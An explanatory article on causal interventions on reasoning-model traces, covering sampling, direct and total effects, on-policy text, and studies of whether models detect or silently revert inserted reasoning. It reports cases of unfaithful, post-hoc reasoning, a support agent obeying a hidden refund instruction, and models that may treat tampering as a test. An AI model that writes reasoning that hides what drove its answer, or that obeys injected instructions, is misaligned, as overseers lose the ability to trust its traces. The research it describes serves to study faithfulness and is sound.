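# Causal interventions on sampled reasoning traces: editing, resampling and replaying

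## What does it mean to intervene on a sampled reasoning trace?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before it gives an answer. In a causal intervention on a trace, a researcher changes part of the text and measures what happens to the answer, to learn which steps the answer depended on. This matters to safety researchers because they read traces to find out why a model did what it did, which only works if the text they read influenced the outcome.

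To test the effect of a line in an ordinary computer program, a researcher can change it, run the program again and compare the outputs. This comparison is harder with a language model because it generates text partly at random, so a second run differs from the first even when nobody has changed anything. Each piece of text also affects what the model generates after it, so a researcher who alters one sentence must decide what to do with all the later ones.

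### How a model samples a trace

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point the model takes the prefix, meaning the prompt and all the text so far, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole text is then a product with one factor per token, which Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, write as

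$$P(x_1 \dots x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid x_1 \dots x_{i-1}).$$

Two settings usually change these probabilities before the model samples a token. Temperature, $t$, divides the raw score $u_l$ that the network gives to each token $l$, so that the token's probability becomes $\exp(u_l/t) / \sum_{m} \exp(u_m/t)$. Values below 1 favour tokens that were already likely. Suppose four candidates have probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02 at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.7 makes the first candidate about six times as likely as the second, up from 3.5 times.

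The other setting, top-p or nucleus sampling, was proposed by Holtzman and colleagues, who attributed incoherent machine text to the long tail of individually unlikely tokens. It keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, gives every other token probability zero, and rescales the rest. With $p = 0.95$ and the original four probabilities, this set is the three most likely tokens, which add up to 0.98, so the fourth is never sampled.

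The sampler then draws one of the remaining tokens at random. A common method is to lay their probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, pick a random number on that line, and emit the token whose segment contains it. In the example, a draw of 0.83 yields the second most likely token, and a draw of 0.65 would have yielded the most likely one. The sampler adds the token to the text, the model computes new probabilities from the longer text, and the cycle repeats until the model emits an end token. A different draw early on therefore changes the input to every later computation. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) calls this loop ancestral sampling when it runs without truncation.

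### One trace out of many

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) selected ten mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they collected one correct and one incorrect trace from the same prompt, using temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95. The traces averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens, so each answer typically followed several thousand random draws.

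A trace is a single sample from the distribution of traces that the model could have written. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that studying one sample is inadequate for causal claims. If a model gets a mathematics problem right only half the time, one wrong answer after an edit doesn't show that the edit caused the error. It is more useful to compare the distributions of answers with and without the edit. A researcher estimates each distribution from many continuations (also called rollouts), which are texts that the model samples from a given prefix through to its answer.

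The usual measure of the distance between two such distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{a} P(a) \log \frac{P(a)}{Q(a)},$$

where $a$ runs over the possible answers. It is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they separate. If $P$ splits evenly between yes and no while $Q$ gives 90% to yes, the divergence is about 0.51 with natural logarithms. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives about 0.37, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense. Nor does it tell a researcher which answer gained. It also becomes infinite if some answer occurs under $P$ and never under $Q$, which can happen by bad luck when the estimate of $Q$ comes from a hundred continuations. For yes/no decisions Macar and colleagues simply subtract one rate from the other and keep the sign.

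### Coming before an answer is not causing it

A sentence that often precedes a given answer may have little effect on it, so finding such sentences is no substitute for an experiment. Macar and colleagues had a model read résumés and decide whether to interview the candidate. Traces with the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in a no 99% of the time, yet the sentence had a minuscule causal effect. The text before it had already settled the decision, so the model would almost always have reached the same one if it had written something else at that point.

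The same thing happens with agents, which are models that act through software tools and whose steps are actions rather than sentences. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent checks the order, decides on a refund, makes the payment and then sends a note to confirm it. The payment call only carries out the decision made one step earlier, although it is the obvious step to blame.

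A model may sometimes make its decision before the trace begins. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the network's internal activations, can recover the model's final answer from activations that precede the reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) similarly recovered decisions about whether to call a tool. Pushing the activations along the direction associated with the decision flipped the model's behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the benchmark, and the trace often contained reasons for the new choice. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), the answer was available early for multiple-choice questions that mostly test recall, but on harder questions the model needed the written reasoning to reach it.

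The text can still affect the answer despite these findings, because an answer that a probe can predict from the activations may still change when the text changes. But the findings do mean that we can't infer a sentence's influence from its position or wording.

### The dilemma in three sentences

Take a model that receives the question "What is 17 x 4 + 5?" and writes the following before it answers 73:

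1. I should multiply first.
2. 17 x 4 = 68.
3. 68 + 5 = 73.

To test whether the multiplication mattered, a researcher changes it to "17 x 4 = 58". The researcher must then decide what should happen to the addition, which still uses 68.

If the addition stays unchanged, it no longer follows from the earlier steps, and the trace has a 58 followed by an unexplained 68. The model can also copy 73 from the last line, so an unchanged answer would be weak evidence that the multiplication was irrelevant to the original run (the one trace and answer the researcher observed).

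If the model rewrites the addition, it may produce "58 + 5 = 63", or it may produce "Wait, 17 x 4 is 68" and still arrive at 73. It may also redo the multiplication as 10 x 4 plus 7 x 4, as it would sometimes have done without the edit. A single new continuation therefore cannot show whether a change came from the edit or from random sampling.

Changing the addition by hand to "58 + 5 = 63" doesn't help much either, because the researcher has then changed two sentences and assumed how the model would respond to the first edit, which is what the researcher wanted to find out.

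### Direct and total effects

Statisticians studied this problem long before it arose for language models, and their vocabulary applies here too. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives the example of a birth-control pill that may cause thrombosis but also prevents pregnancy, which itself encourages thrombosis. The total effect of the pill is how much taking it changes the risk of thrombosis when everything else, including pregnancy, is free to respond. The direct effect is how much it changes that risk when intermediate factors such as pregnancy are held fixed. The two effects can differ in size and even in sign.

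In a trace, the step under study plays the part of the pill, the later steps play the part of pregnancy, and the answer is the thrombosis. Write $a_k$ for the step in position $k$, $a'_k$ for its replacement, $Y$ for a numerical score of the outcome and $y$ for the score of the original run. Then

$$\text{total effect} = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid do(a_k := a'_k),\ \text{later steps respond}\,] - y,$$

$$\text{direct effect} = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid do(a_k := a'_k),\ \text{later steps as in the original run}\,] - y.$$

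Pearl's $do$ notation means that a variable is set from outside rather than observed, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over whatever remains random. "Later steps respond" is ambiguous, because they can respond with new random draws or with the original ones. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) defines a separate total effect for each case.

The direct effect also depends on the values at which the later steps are held. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the treatment works only with aspirin. If aspirin is held at its untreated level, which is none, the treatment has no direct effect, but if the patient is given aspirin regardless of treatment, it has one. The definition above holds later steps at their original values, which Pearl calls the natural version of the direct effect. This version is hard to measure in medicine because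 it requires the same patient both with and without treatment. It is easy to measure in a reasoning trace because the original text is saved and the researcher can rerun the model from any prefix as often as the budget allows. However, it awkwardly combines an edited step with text that the model wrote in response to the unedited one.

### On-policy and off-policy text

Researchers describe the problem with that combination using a term from reinforcement learning, "policy". A policy is the probability distribution over possible continuations that a model and its sampling settings define for each prefix. The settings are part of the policy because, for example, a top-p of 0.95 excludes some tokens that the same network would occasionally produce at a top-p of 1.

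Macar and colleagues call new text on-policy when the model "could have plausibly produced" it after the preceding words, and off-policy otherwise. Their examples of off-policy text are handwritten sentences and sentences from another context. Whether a text is on-policy therefore depends on its prefix. "68 + 5 = 73" is on-policy after "17 x 4 = 68" but off-policy after "17 x 4 = 58", even though the model wrote it.

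That definition depends on what "plausibly" means. Before truncation, every token has a probability above zero, so the model could in principle produce any text. Low probability alone doesn't make a trace implausible, either. If each of 4,200 tokens had a 90% chance, the whole trace would have a probability below $10^{-192}$, and the model would still have written it in the normal way.

Inserted sentences can affect a model's decisions less than sampled ones even when their words are chosen to be likely under the model. Macar and colleagues had an automated agent write insertions with access to token probabilities, and these still changed the model's decisions less than sentences the model had sampled at the same position. They suggest that matching the model's distribution matters more than raw token probability, but they tested only one blackmail scenario, so this may not hold in general.

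Even in reinforcement learning, where "on-policy" has the stricter meaning of data that the current policy generated, training data doesn't always meet that definition. According to *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026), the software that trains a model and the software that samples from it may assign different probabilities to the same text, even with identical weights. It makes more sense to treat on-policy as a matter of degree. When a researcher changes a trace but holds later steps fixed, Mahale measures how on-policy those steps are by the probability that the policy would have produced them after the change.

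### Four ways to treat the later text

Researchers have answered the question about the addition in four ways.

- Keep the later text. The researcher alters or deletes one step, leaves the rest alone and asks for the answer, which targets the direct effect. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) lists changes of this sort among its negative results and blames redundancy, since the model can recover the correct answer from other steps.
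- Continue from the edit. The researcher writes "17 x 4 = 58" into the trace and lets the model carry on. Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023, by the account in *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026): they inserted a mistake and regenerated the remainder. *Project Ariadne* (2026) replaces a step with a thought that contradicts it and samples the later steps again. This targets a total effect, but the model has to continue from words that it did not choose.
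- Resample from before the step. The researcher cuts the trace just ahead of the multiplication and lets the model write everything from there, many times over. All of the text is on-policy. But a competent model will write 68 nearly every time, so the alternative of interest may never turn up, and each attempt also redraws every later step.
- Replay the original random draws. The later text responds to the change, but the sampler reuses the random numbers of the original run, so that fresh luck does not add differences of its own. Shah calls this hard once the texts diverge and leaves it as a refinement; Mahale takes it up.

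### A chain with a known answer

With a real trace nobody knows the true influence of each step, so it is hard to tell whether a method has found it. Mahale therefore works with an artificial chain of four steps, each either 0 or 1:

$$a_0,\ a_1,\ a_2 \sim \text{fair coin flips}, \qquad a_3 = \begin{cases} a_1 & \text{with probability } q = 0.9 \\ 1 - a_1 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad y = 0.5\,a_1 + 0.5\,a_3.$$

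In Mahale's version, $a_1$ is a retrieval and $a_3$ is a tool call. If we read the example as a reasoning trace, $a_1$ is a fact that the model recalls, correctly or not, and $a_3$ is a later sentence that usually repeats the fact but occasionally reverses it. The recalled fact affects the outcome both directly and through $a_3$. Steps $a_0$ and $a_2$ are filler and do not affect the outcome.

The original run is $(0, 1, 1, 1)$, with $y = 1$. A random number decides whether $a_3$ copies or reverses. It copies if the number is below 0.9, and in this run the number was 0.770. The chain produces this run with a probability of about 11%. Over all runs, $y$ is 1 in 45% of cases, 0 in 45% and 0.5 in 10%. The log of this run shows three 1s before a good outcome, but it doesn't show that $a_2$ was the one that did not matter.

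The chain leaves out a great deal. Its steps have no wording, so the model cannot restate a deleted idea in other terms, and it has no mechanism for detecting and correcting mistakes. Mahale presents the results as statements about estimators on a known structure, not about any deployed system. The chain works well for that narrower purpose because a few lines of algebra give the true effect of every step.

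## What does an edit measure if the later text stays fixed?

To keep the later text fixed, a researcher takes the saved original run, replaces step $i$, and leaves steps $i+1$ onward unchanged. The model then computes the probability of the original answer in one pass over the edited text, without generating any new text.

When the later text stays fixed, the model samples nothing, so the measurement has no sampling noise. It takes one pass, while comparing answer rates takes a hundred or so continuations. It can also detect changes too small to flip the answer.

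### The log-probability score

Write $h$ for the prefix before the step, $s$ for the original step, $s'$ for its replacement, $z$ for all the later text and $A$ for the original answer. The score is

$$\log p(A \mid h, s, z) - \log p(A \mid h, s', z).$$

With natural logarithms, a score of 0.7 means the edit roughly halved the probability of the answer. A score of zero means the edit did not change that probability, and a negative score means the edit raised it.

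Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) call this quantity static faithfulness in *LIFT*. "Faithfulness" usually refers to whether an answer depends on the stated reasoning. They draw each replacement from a collection of about 350,000 arithmetic equations and Wikidata facts, choosing one that is on a related subject but otherwise unlike the original step. The model then rewrites the replacement in the style of the original, and all later steps stay unchanged.

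Papers that report such a score can use the same formula but treat the later text differently, so their methods are worth checking. The main score in *LIFT* also uses it, but the model regenerates the later steps after the edit. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ye, Wong and colleagues, 2026) corrupts a step, deletes everything after it, and reports the percentage fall in the model's preference for the correct answer over its strongest rival. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the fall exceeded 96% for two of the three models. This is not a direct effect, because with the later steps deleted, those models had nowhere else to read the answer from.

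Swaroop and colleagues measured all three variants on the same models, so their results are useful for comparing the variants. The figures below are for models they fine-tuned only to give correct answers. SVAMP contains short arithmetic word problems, and StrategyQA contains yes/no questions that require combining several facts.

| Model | Benchmark | Later steps kept | Later steps regenerated | Step and all later steps deleted |
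|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 1.10 | 1.16 | 3.95 |
| Mistral-7B | SVAMP | 2.05 | 1.04 | 2.91 |
| Mistral-7B | StrategyQA | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 0.43 | 0.58 | 3.47 |
| Qwen3-8B | SVAMP | 0.36 | 0.54 | 1.93 |
| Qwen3-8B | StrategyQA | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 0.30 | 0.59 | 2.54 |
| Qwen3-4B | SVAMP | 0.37 | 0.47 | 1.54 |
| Qwen3-4B | StrategyQA | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.15 |

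Keeping the later steps gives a lower score than regenerating them in seven of the nine rows, and Swaroop and colleagues describe it as the more conservative measure. The evidence for that is weaker than the seven rows suggest, because only two of the nine differences clearly exceed the reported margins of error, and they point in opposite directions. With the later steps kept, Qwen3-4B scores lower on GSM8K, while Mistral-7B scores about twice as high on SVAMP. The gap to the last column is much larger, but deleting a step and everything after it removes more information than that one step contains.

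### Why the held text is off-policy

If the researcher samples the replacement step $s'$ from the model at the position of the original step $s$, rather than writing it by hand, the replacement is on-policy but the later text $z$ still isn't. The model sampled $z$ after reading $s$, and the edited trace places it after $s'$.

A researcher can measure the mismatch by running the model over the later text twice, once behind each version of the step:

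$$\Delta = \log \pi(z \mid h, s') - \log \pi(z \mid h, s),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy. If $\Delta$ is zero, the later text is as likely after the edit as before. In the arithmetic example, if the line "68 + 5 = 73" had a probability of 0.8 after the correct multiplication and 0.001 after the wrong one, $\Delta$ would be about −6.7. The total is a sum over tokens, so it also shows where the trouble lies. Here nearly all of it would fall on the 68.

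Some negative values are to be expected. Averaged over all the continuations that the model could write after the original step, $\Delta$ equals minus the KL divergence between the two distributions of later text,

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h, s)}[\Delta] = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid h, s) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid h, s')\big),$$

which is never above zero. There is an awkward side to this. A strongly negative $\Delta$ is a warning that the held text doesn't fit, but it is also evidence that the later text depended on the step. That dependence is part of the step's influence, and it is the part that the score leaves out.

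Some researchers check edited traces using perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. Ye and colleagues reject corrupted arithmetic traces whose perplexity is more than 1.5 times that of the original trace. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* uses a related measure, attainability, for traces with many steps removed. Attainability is 1 when the shortened trace has the same perplexity as the full one, and 0 when its perplexity matches that of stating the answer to a hard problem immediately. The minimum acceptable value in the study is 0.8.

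Both checks catch gibberish, but they can easily miss a single contradiction because it barely changes the average. A loss of 6.7 on one line of a 1,000-token trace changes the average by 0.0067 per token and raises the perplexity by less than 1%.

### Why reweighting does not repair the mismatch

If the old continuations come from the wrong distribution, it is tempting to correct for that statistically. Importance sampling does this by giving each saved continuation the weight

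$$w(z) = \frac{\pi(z \mid h, s')}{\pi(z \mid h, s)} = e^{\Delta},$$

so that text which the edit makes more likely counts for more. In principle the weighted average of the saved answers then equals the average that the researcher would get by sampling after the edit.

Reweighting works well on a small scale. In 1,000 runs of the four-step chain with $a_1 = 1$, about 900 have $a_3 = 1$ and about 100 have $a_3 = 0$, because the last step copies $a_1$ with probability 0.9. To learn what would happen if $a_1$ were 0, the researcher gives each of the 900 runs a weight of 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, and each of the 100 a weight of 0.9/0.1, or 9. The weighted totals are 100 and 900, which is the correct split.

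Suppose the later text is 1,000 tokens long and the edit lowers the log-probability by an average of 0.1 per token. Each token is then about 10% less likely, which easily passes the perplexity limit of 1.5. But the differences add up to −100, so the continuation gets a weight of $e^{-100}$, or about $4 \times 10^{-44}$. The traces that Bogdan, Macar and colleagues collected were about four times as long.

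Tiny weights are a problem because they are unequal. If they were all equally small, a researcher could rescale them. The weights average exactly 1 over everything the model could have written after the original step, so continuations with tiny weights must be offset by others with very large ones. Those others fit the edited step, and the model almost never writes them after the original. In a sample of realistic size, the saved continuation that happens to fit the edited step least badly gets nearly all of the weight, so the estimate depends almost entirely on that one run.

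Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that in a fairly general setting the number of samples needed is about $e^{D}$, where $D$ is the KL divergence of the target distribution from the sampling distribution. A divergence of 100 would require about $10^{43}$ continuations. This $D$ is an average over text written after the edit, so the $\Delta$ of one saved continuation does not determine it, but both grow with length as long as the edit keeps affecting what the model writes. Reweighting remains usable when the text held fixed is short or hardly depends on the step.

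Top-p sampling adds a separate problem. If it excluded a token after the original step, that token never appears there in the saved text, and reweighting the text cannot correct for its absence.

### How the later text hides a step's influence

Much of a reasoning trace restates what came before, so the model can often copy the answer from the later text, as with the 73 in the arithmetic example. The score would then be close to zero, even if the original run reached 73 only because the model had worked out 68. Later steps may override an edit precisely because they carry forward what the original step contributed. Being overridden therefore doesn't show that a step is decorative, although Swaroop and colleagues suggest this interpretation of low static faithfulness.

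Experiments on longer traces fit this account. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, deleted one step at a time from correct mathematical traces by four reasoning models and kept the rest. A judge then read each edited trace and gave an answer. Between 0% and 8.9% of deletions changed that answer, depending on the model and the benchmark. They also showed the judge only part of each trace. For QwQ-32B, the judge always recovered the answer from the last 5% of the steps, but it needed at least the first half of a trace to reach 75% to 85% accuracy.

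The deletion result could also mean that the models didn't need most of their reasoning. Zhai and colleagues found that a model forced to stop and answer after its first step was often right. In six of their eight combinations of model and benchmark, the first step was enough for at least half of the correct traces. On problems this easy, deleting a step may have no effect because the step contributed nothing.

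*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* partly separates the two explanations. Its analysis covers only problems that the model got wrong in at least four of five attempts without reasoning, and it removes steps that give away the answer on their own. Even so, changing one step at a time rarely had a meaningful effect. Deleting a step, replacing it with repetitions of "Let me think..." and paraphrasing it produced highly correlated outcomes. Since paraphrasing preserves a step's meaning while deletion removes it, a test that barely distinguishes the two is not measuring how much the model relied on that meaning.

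Zhai and colleagues distinguish whether a model still needs a step to reach the answer from whether it generated the step in vain. Deleting a step from a finished trace can address only the first question.

### How a contradiction can exaggerate it

Keeping the later text fixed can also inflate the score. If the edit makes the text inconsistent, the model may become less sure of its answer, and that loss of confidence would be measured as influence even if the step had played no part in the original run.

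This might explain why Mistral-7B scored 2.05 on SVAMP with the later steps kept and 1.04 when it could rewrite them, although Swaroop and colleagues don't isolate the cause. They acknowledge that an unnatural or inconsistent step can shift the distribution of the final answer. When they selected training data with their regenerated score, they discarded traces that scored above 8 because these were typically incoherent. A large drop in log-probability therefore doesn't prove dependence. Macar and colleagues similarly say that artificial edits in general can understate or distort causal influence.

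One way to reduce the contradiction is to edit some of the later text as well. *Causal Consistency Regularization* (2025) trains an editor model partly on the KL divergence between the answer distributions given the original and edited traces. The editor can make up to three successive edits, so it may change a key name in one sentence and then change a later sentence to match. This makes the text more coherent, but the measured effect is then that of all the edits combined rather than the first edit alone.

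Restatement lowers the score and contradiction can raise it, so a researcher can't treat the result as either a lower or an upper bound on the step's total influence.

### The case for holding the text fixed

The score measures a natural direct effect, a concept that Mahale traces to Pearl and, before him, to Robins and Greenland. It is the right quantity for a researcher who wants to know whether a step affects the answer other than through the sentences that follow it.

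*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) adds a hint to the prompt but keeps the original reasoning trace, so any change in the answer must come from the hint without passing through new text. A separate measurement keeps the original prompt and swaps in the trace that the hint would have produced. Someone who wants to know whether a trace reveals what drove an answer needs to measure the influence that bypasses the trace, and letting the trace change in response to the hint would obscure that influence.

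The mistake is to take a direct effect for the whole of a step's influence, and the four-step chain shows how far apart they can be. In the original run, $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ were all 1 and the outcome, $y = 0.5\,a_1 + 0.5\,a_3$, was also 1. To find the direct effect of step 1, the researcher redraws $a_1$ with a fair coin and keeps $a_3$ at 1. Half the time $a_1$ comes out as 1 again and $y$ stays at 1. The other half it comes out as 0 and $y$ falls to 0.5. The average is 0.75, so

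$$\text{direct effect of step 1} = 0.75 - 1 = -0.25.$$

The same procedure correctly gives exactly zero for the two filler steps, $a_0$ and $a_2$. But if the outcome were $y = a_3$, the direct effect of step 1 would also be zero, even though letting $a_3$ respond to the redrawn $a_1$ would halve the expected outcome. A trace whose answer is copied from its last line is close to this case.

### How plausible was the held text?

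Mahale proposes reporting, next to each direct effect, the probability that the policy would have produced the held steps after the redraw. In the chain, the held step is $a_3 = 1$. The policy produces this step with probability 0.9 if the redrawn $a_1$ is still 1, and with probability 0.1 if $a_1$ has changed to 0. A simulation gave 0.899 and 0.097.

Pooling them is useless because the average stays the same however closely the last step follows the first. The average of 0.9 and 0.1 is 0.5, and so is the average of 0.99 and 0.01. Mahale measured pooled figures of 0.483 in one case and 0.482 in the other, and says an earlier version of the work mistakenly presented the pooled figure as informative.

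The figure for changed steps is the relevant one, because redraws that left $a_1$ unchanged contribute nothing to the effect. All of the −0.25 comes from runs in which the policy would have written the held step one time in ten. That probability can't be read from the effect. If $a_3$ copied $a_1$ 99% of the time, the direct effect in this run would still be −0.25, but the policy would write the held step after only one changed draw in a hundred.

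This evidence comes from a single-author draft, dated September 2026, that tests the method only on synthetic chains. These chains also leave out one of the two biases, because their outcome is a formula that gives a sensible value for any combination of steps. A language model that reads contradictory text, however, may react to the contradiction.

A researcher working with real traces should still separate replacements that change a step's meaning from those that only reword it. A long passage has a tiny probability under any prefix, so the researcher would report $\Delta$ for each group instead of the probability itself.

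## Does a model continue from inserted text as if it had written it?

After editing a step, a researcher can discard the later text and let the model continue from the edit. The new text is on-policy, because the model samples it from $\pi(\cdot \mid h, s')$, but the replacement step $s'$ may not be. If the model would almost never write $s'$ after the prefix $h$, its continuation may be a poor guide to its normal behavior.

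### The added-mistakes test

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced an early version of this method in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They tested a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on eight multiple-choice benchmarks, where its traces averaged only four sentences. For each test, a version of the model without assistant training rewrote one sentence of a trace to include a mistake, and the assistant then continued from that sentence.

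One question stated that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those own at least four. The correct answer is 7.2%. After a mistake changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the choices, and picked 4.67%.

The score is roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over the positions of the mistake. It ranged from 0.07 on easy school science questions to 0.52 on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems. Lanham and colleagues treated a low score as a sign of post-hoc reasoning, which the model produces after it has settled on a conclusion.

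The score also counts answers that would have changed after a fresh continuation with no mistake. This could matter on AQuA, where the model was right only 43% of the time. When the researchers cut the trace short and asked for an answer without sampling new reasoning, the scores were 0.05 to 0.11 lower on every benchmark. The difference could come from the misleading content of the mistakes or from the extra sampling.

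An unchanged answer is even harder to interpret. In the arithmetic example, if the model corrects the 58 to 68 and still answers 73, it has relied on the 68 after all, because it worked that number out again.

*Project Ariadne*, which contradicts an agent's first reasoning step, has this problem because it counts a nearly identical final answer as a violation of faithfulness. It reports violation rates of 92% for general knowledge, 96% for science and 20% for mathematics. But it also reports that the agent often identified the contradiction in later steps and returned to its usual answer. In those cases the agent responded to the inserted text by rejecting it, so the unchanged answer doesn't show that it ignored its trace. The figures are also weak evidence because the paper describes 500 queries in its setup but 30 traces in its discussion.

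### Three reactions that distort the estimate

A model may detect that it did not write the inserted text, and may then discount the whole passage, refuse to continue, or treat the situation as a test. In that case, the measured effect includes a reaction to the tampering, which would be absent if the model had written the same words itself. This reaction can change the answer in any direction.

It may also return to the answer it would otherwise have given, without any comment on the insertion. This silent reversion pushes the estimate towards zero. Suppose the model abandons the inserted content in a share $\rho$ of continuations and gives its original answer in all of them. Then

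$$\text{measured shift} = (1 - \rho) \times \text{shift when the model follows the insertion}.$$

If an insertion would change 60% of answers when the model follows it, but the model abandons it half the time ($\rho = 0.5$), the researcher sees only 30% of answers change. If $\rho$ were the same for every step, the steps would still be ranked correctly. But $\rho$ probably varies, because an arithmetic slip is easier to undo than a wrong assumption about what the question means, so the ranking is probably unreliable too.

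Ordinary error correction is different because any flawed text can trigger it, including the model's own. If a model corrects most of its own mistakes at some point in a trace, then a mistake there has little total effect. But a researcher can't conclude from this that the correct step was unimportant. The correction rate for inserted mistakes may also be higher than the rate for the model's own, because the model was likely enough to write its own mistakes that they may be harder for it to detect.

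### Detection and reversion in Claude Opus 4.5

In prefilling, researchers write the beginning of a model's output and let the model continue. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models detect such text and how often they abandon it.

A model might reject harmful text because of its content, without detecting that someone inserted it. The researchers therefore used 1,527 trivial choices, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbuster games. They asked each question in seven wordings and kept those on which a model chose the same option every time, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5. They then inserted text that favoured the other option, in one of three places:

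- Thinking: a passage of reasoning that leans towards the other option and stops mid-sentence.
- Direct answer: the first 25 words or so of a reply that favours the other option.
- Past turn: a complete earlier reply that favours the other option, after which the user asks for one final answer.

After the model responded, the researchers asked it whether it had written all of its earlier text and made it answer without reasoning. A separate model judged whether the initial response ended up opposing the inserted position.

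Opus 4.5 detected tampered thinking with a balanced accuracy of 67.6%, where chance is 50%. Balanced accuracy is the average of how often the model flagged tampered text and how often it accepted untampered text. Opus 4.5 never flagged untampered text, so it caught about 35% of the tampered cases. It reverted in 48.6% of the tampered cases.

Detection accuracy and reversion were barely correlated (0.08) across all models, kinds of tampering and directions of the inserted argument. Showing that a model fails to detect insertions therefore doesn't rule out reversion.

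Flagging and reverting did overlap for Opus 4.5 with tampered thinking. It reverted without flagging the text in 25% of cases and flagged the text but followed it in 11%. By subtraction, it did both in about 24% and neither in about 40%. It reverted in roughly two thirds of the cases it flagged and two fifths of those it didn't. This might mean that detection leads to reversion, but the reverse is also possible because the question came after the response. A mismatch between the option the reasoning favours and the one the answer favours is a clue to tampering. Opus 4.5 cited such a contradiction in 16% of the cases where it gave reasons for flagging tampered thinking.

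Detection and reversion also depended on different features of the text. When another model rephrased the inserted text, the odds that Opus 4.5 would flag it rose almost fivefold, while reversion barely changed. The odds of reversion were about 32 times as high when the inserted text argued against the model's preference as when it argued for it. Making inserted text sound more like the model should therefore make it harder to detect, but won't stop the model from abandoning the text.

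Removing the continuations in which the model openly objects would not solve the problem either. Among the reversions after tampered thinking, 35% gave the preferred answer without acknowledging the inserted position. Most of the others changed position with a phrase such as "actually" or "on reflection", which also occurs in ordinary reasoning. Only 29% explicitly corrected the earlier text.

### How far these figures apply to real traces

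Wang and colleagues could not insert text into the hidden reasoning of closed models such as Opus 4.5, so they switched that reasoning off and imitated it at the start of the visible response, after an opening thinking tag. Opus 4.5 cited an unusual structure in 97% of its explanations for flagging such a response, and the researchers attribute this mainly to the tag. The detection rate may therefore reflect the imitation more than any ability to recognise changes to a real trace.

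How the researchers asked the question also had a large effect. When Opus 4.5 could reason before judging, its balanced accuracy for tampered thinking rose to 96%. Warning the model about inserted text at the start of the conversation raised its reversion rate by 17 to 45 percentage points, depending on the kind of tampering. The 67.6% and 48.6% figures are therefore specific to one experimental setup.

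The reversion rate is also hard to interpret because a model with a stable preference for indie games may choose them whatever the reasoning contains, even if it wrote that reasoning itself. The researchers can't easily check this, because they selected questions on which the model almost never argues for the other side. They acknowledge that they can't cleanly separate a response to tampering from a return to the model's usual answers.

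### Near-chance detection in open models

*Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found much weaker detection. The study tested four open models (GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B-Thinking), which let researchers place text directly in the reasoning trace. The problems came from two multiple-choice benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, and from a mathematics competition.

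The researchers used six modifications: inserting an irrelevant step, removing a step, deleting the last half of the trace, paraphrasing a step, paraphrasing the whole passage, and replacing the trace with another model's trace for the same problem. In the detection tests they left half of the traces unmodified, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

Without a warning that someone might have modified the trace, detection accuracy was at chance. When the instructions included the warning, accuracy was usually modestly above 50%, but the difference from chance was often not statistically significant. On the two multiple-choice benchmarks, models mostly failed to detect even the deletion of the last half of a trace.

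In one condition, which closely resembles an edit-and-continue test, the model received the first half of a trace, possibly modified, and had to finish the reasoning while noting any sign of tampering. Accuracy was mostly similar to or lower than in the tests on finished traces, and sometimes fell below 50%.

Models were also no better at detecting changes to their own traces than to another model's. On MMLU-Pro, none of the four models showed a statistically significant difference. Napa and colleagues conclude that the models were detecting abnormal reasoning in general and had no special knowledge of their own reasoning.

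The models could spot only a limited range of changes. In another test, the researchers told the models that a step had been changed and asked which one. On MMLU-Pro, the models located an irrelevant sentence about the Amazon rainforest between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time, but their accuracy for deleted or paraphrased steps was in the low single digits. When the researchers repeated the detection test with an inserted sentence that was relevant to the problem but did not follow from the reasoning, accuracy dropped well below chance. A typical added mistake is also on topic, so these models would probably not flag it.

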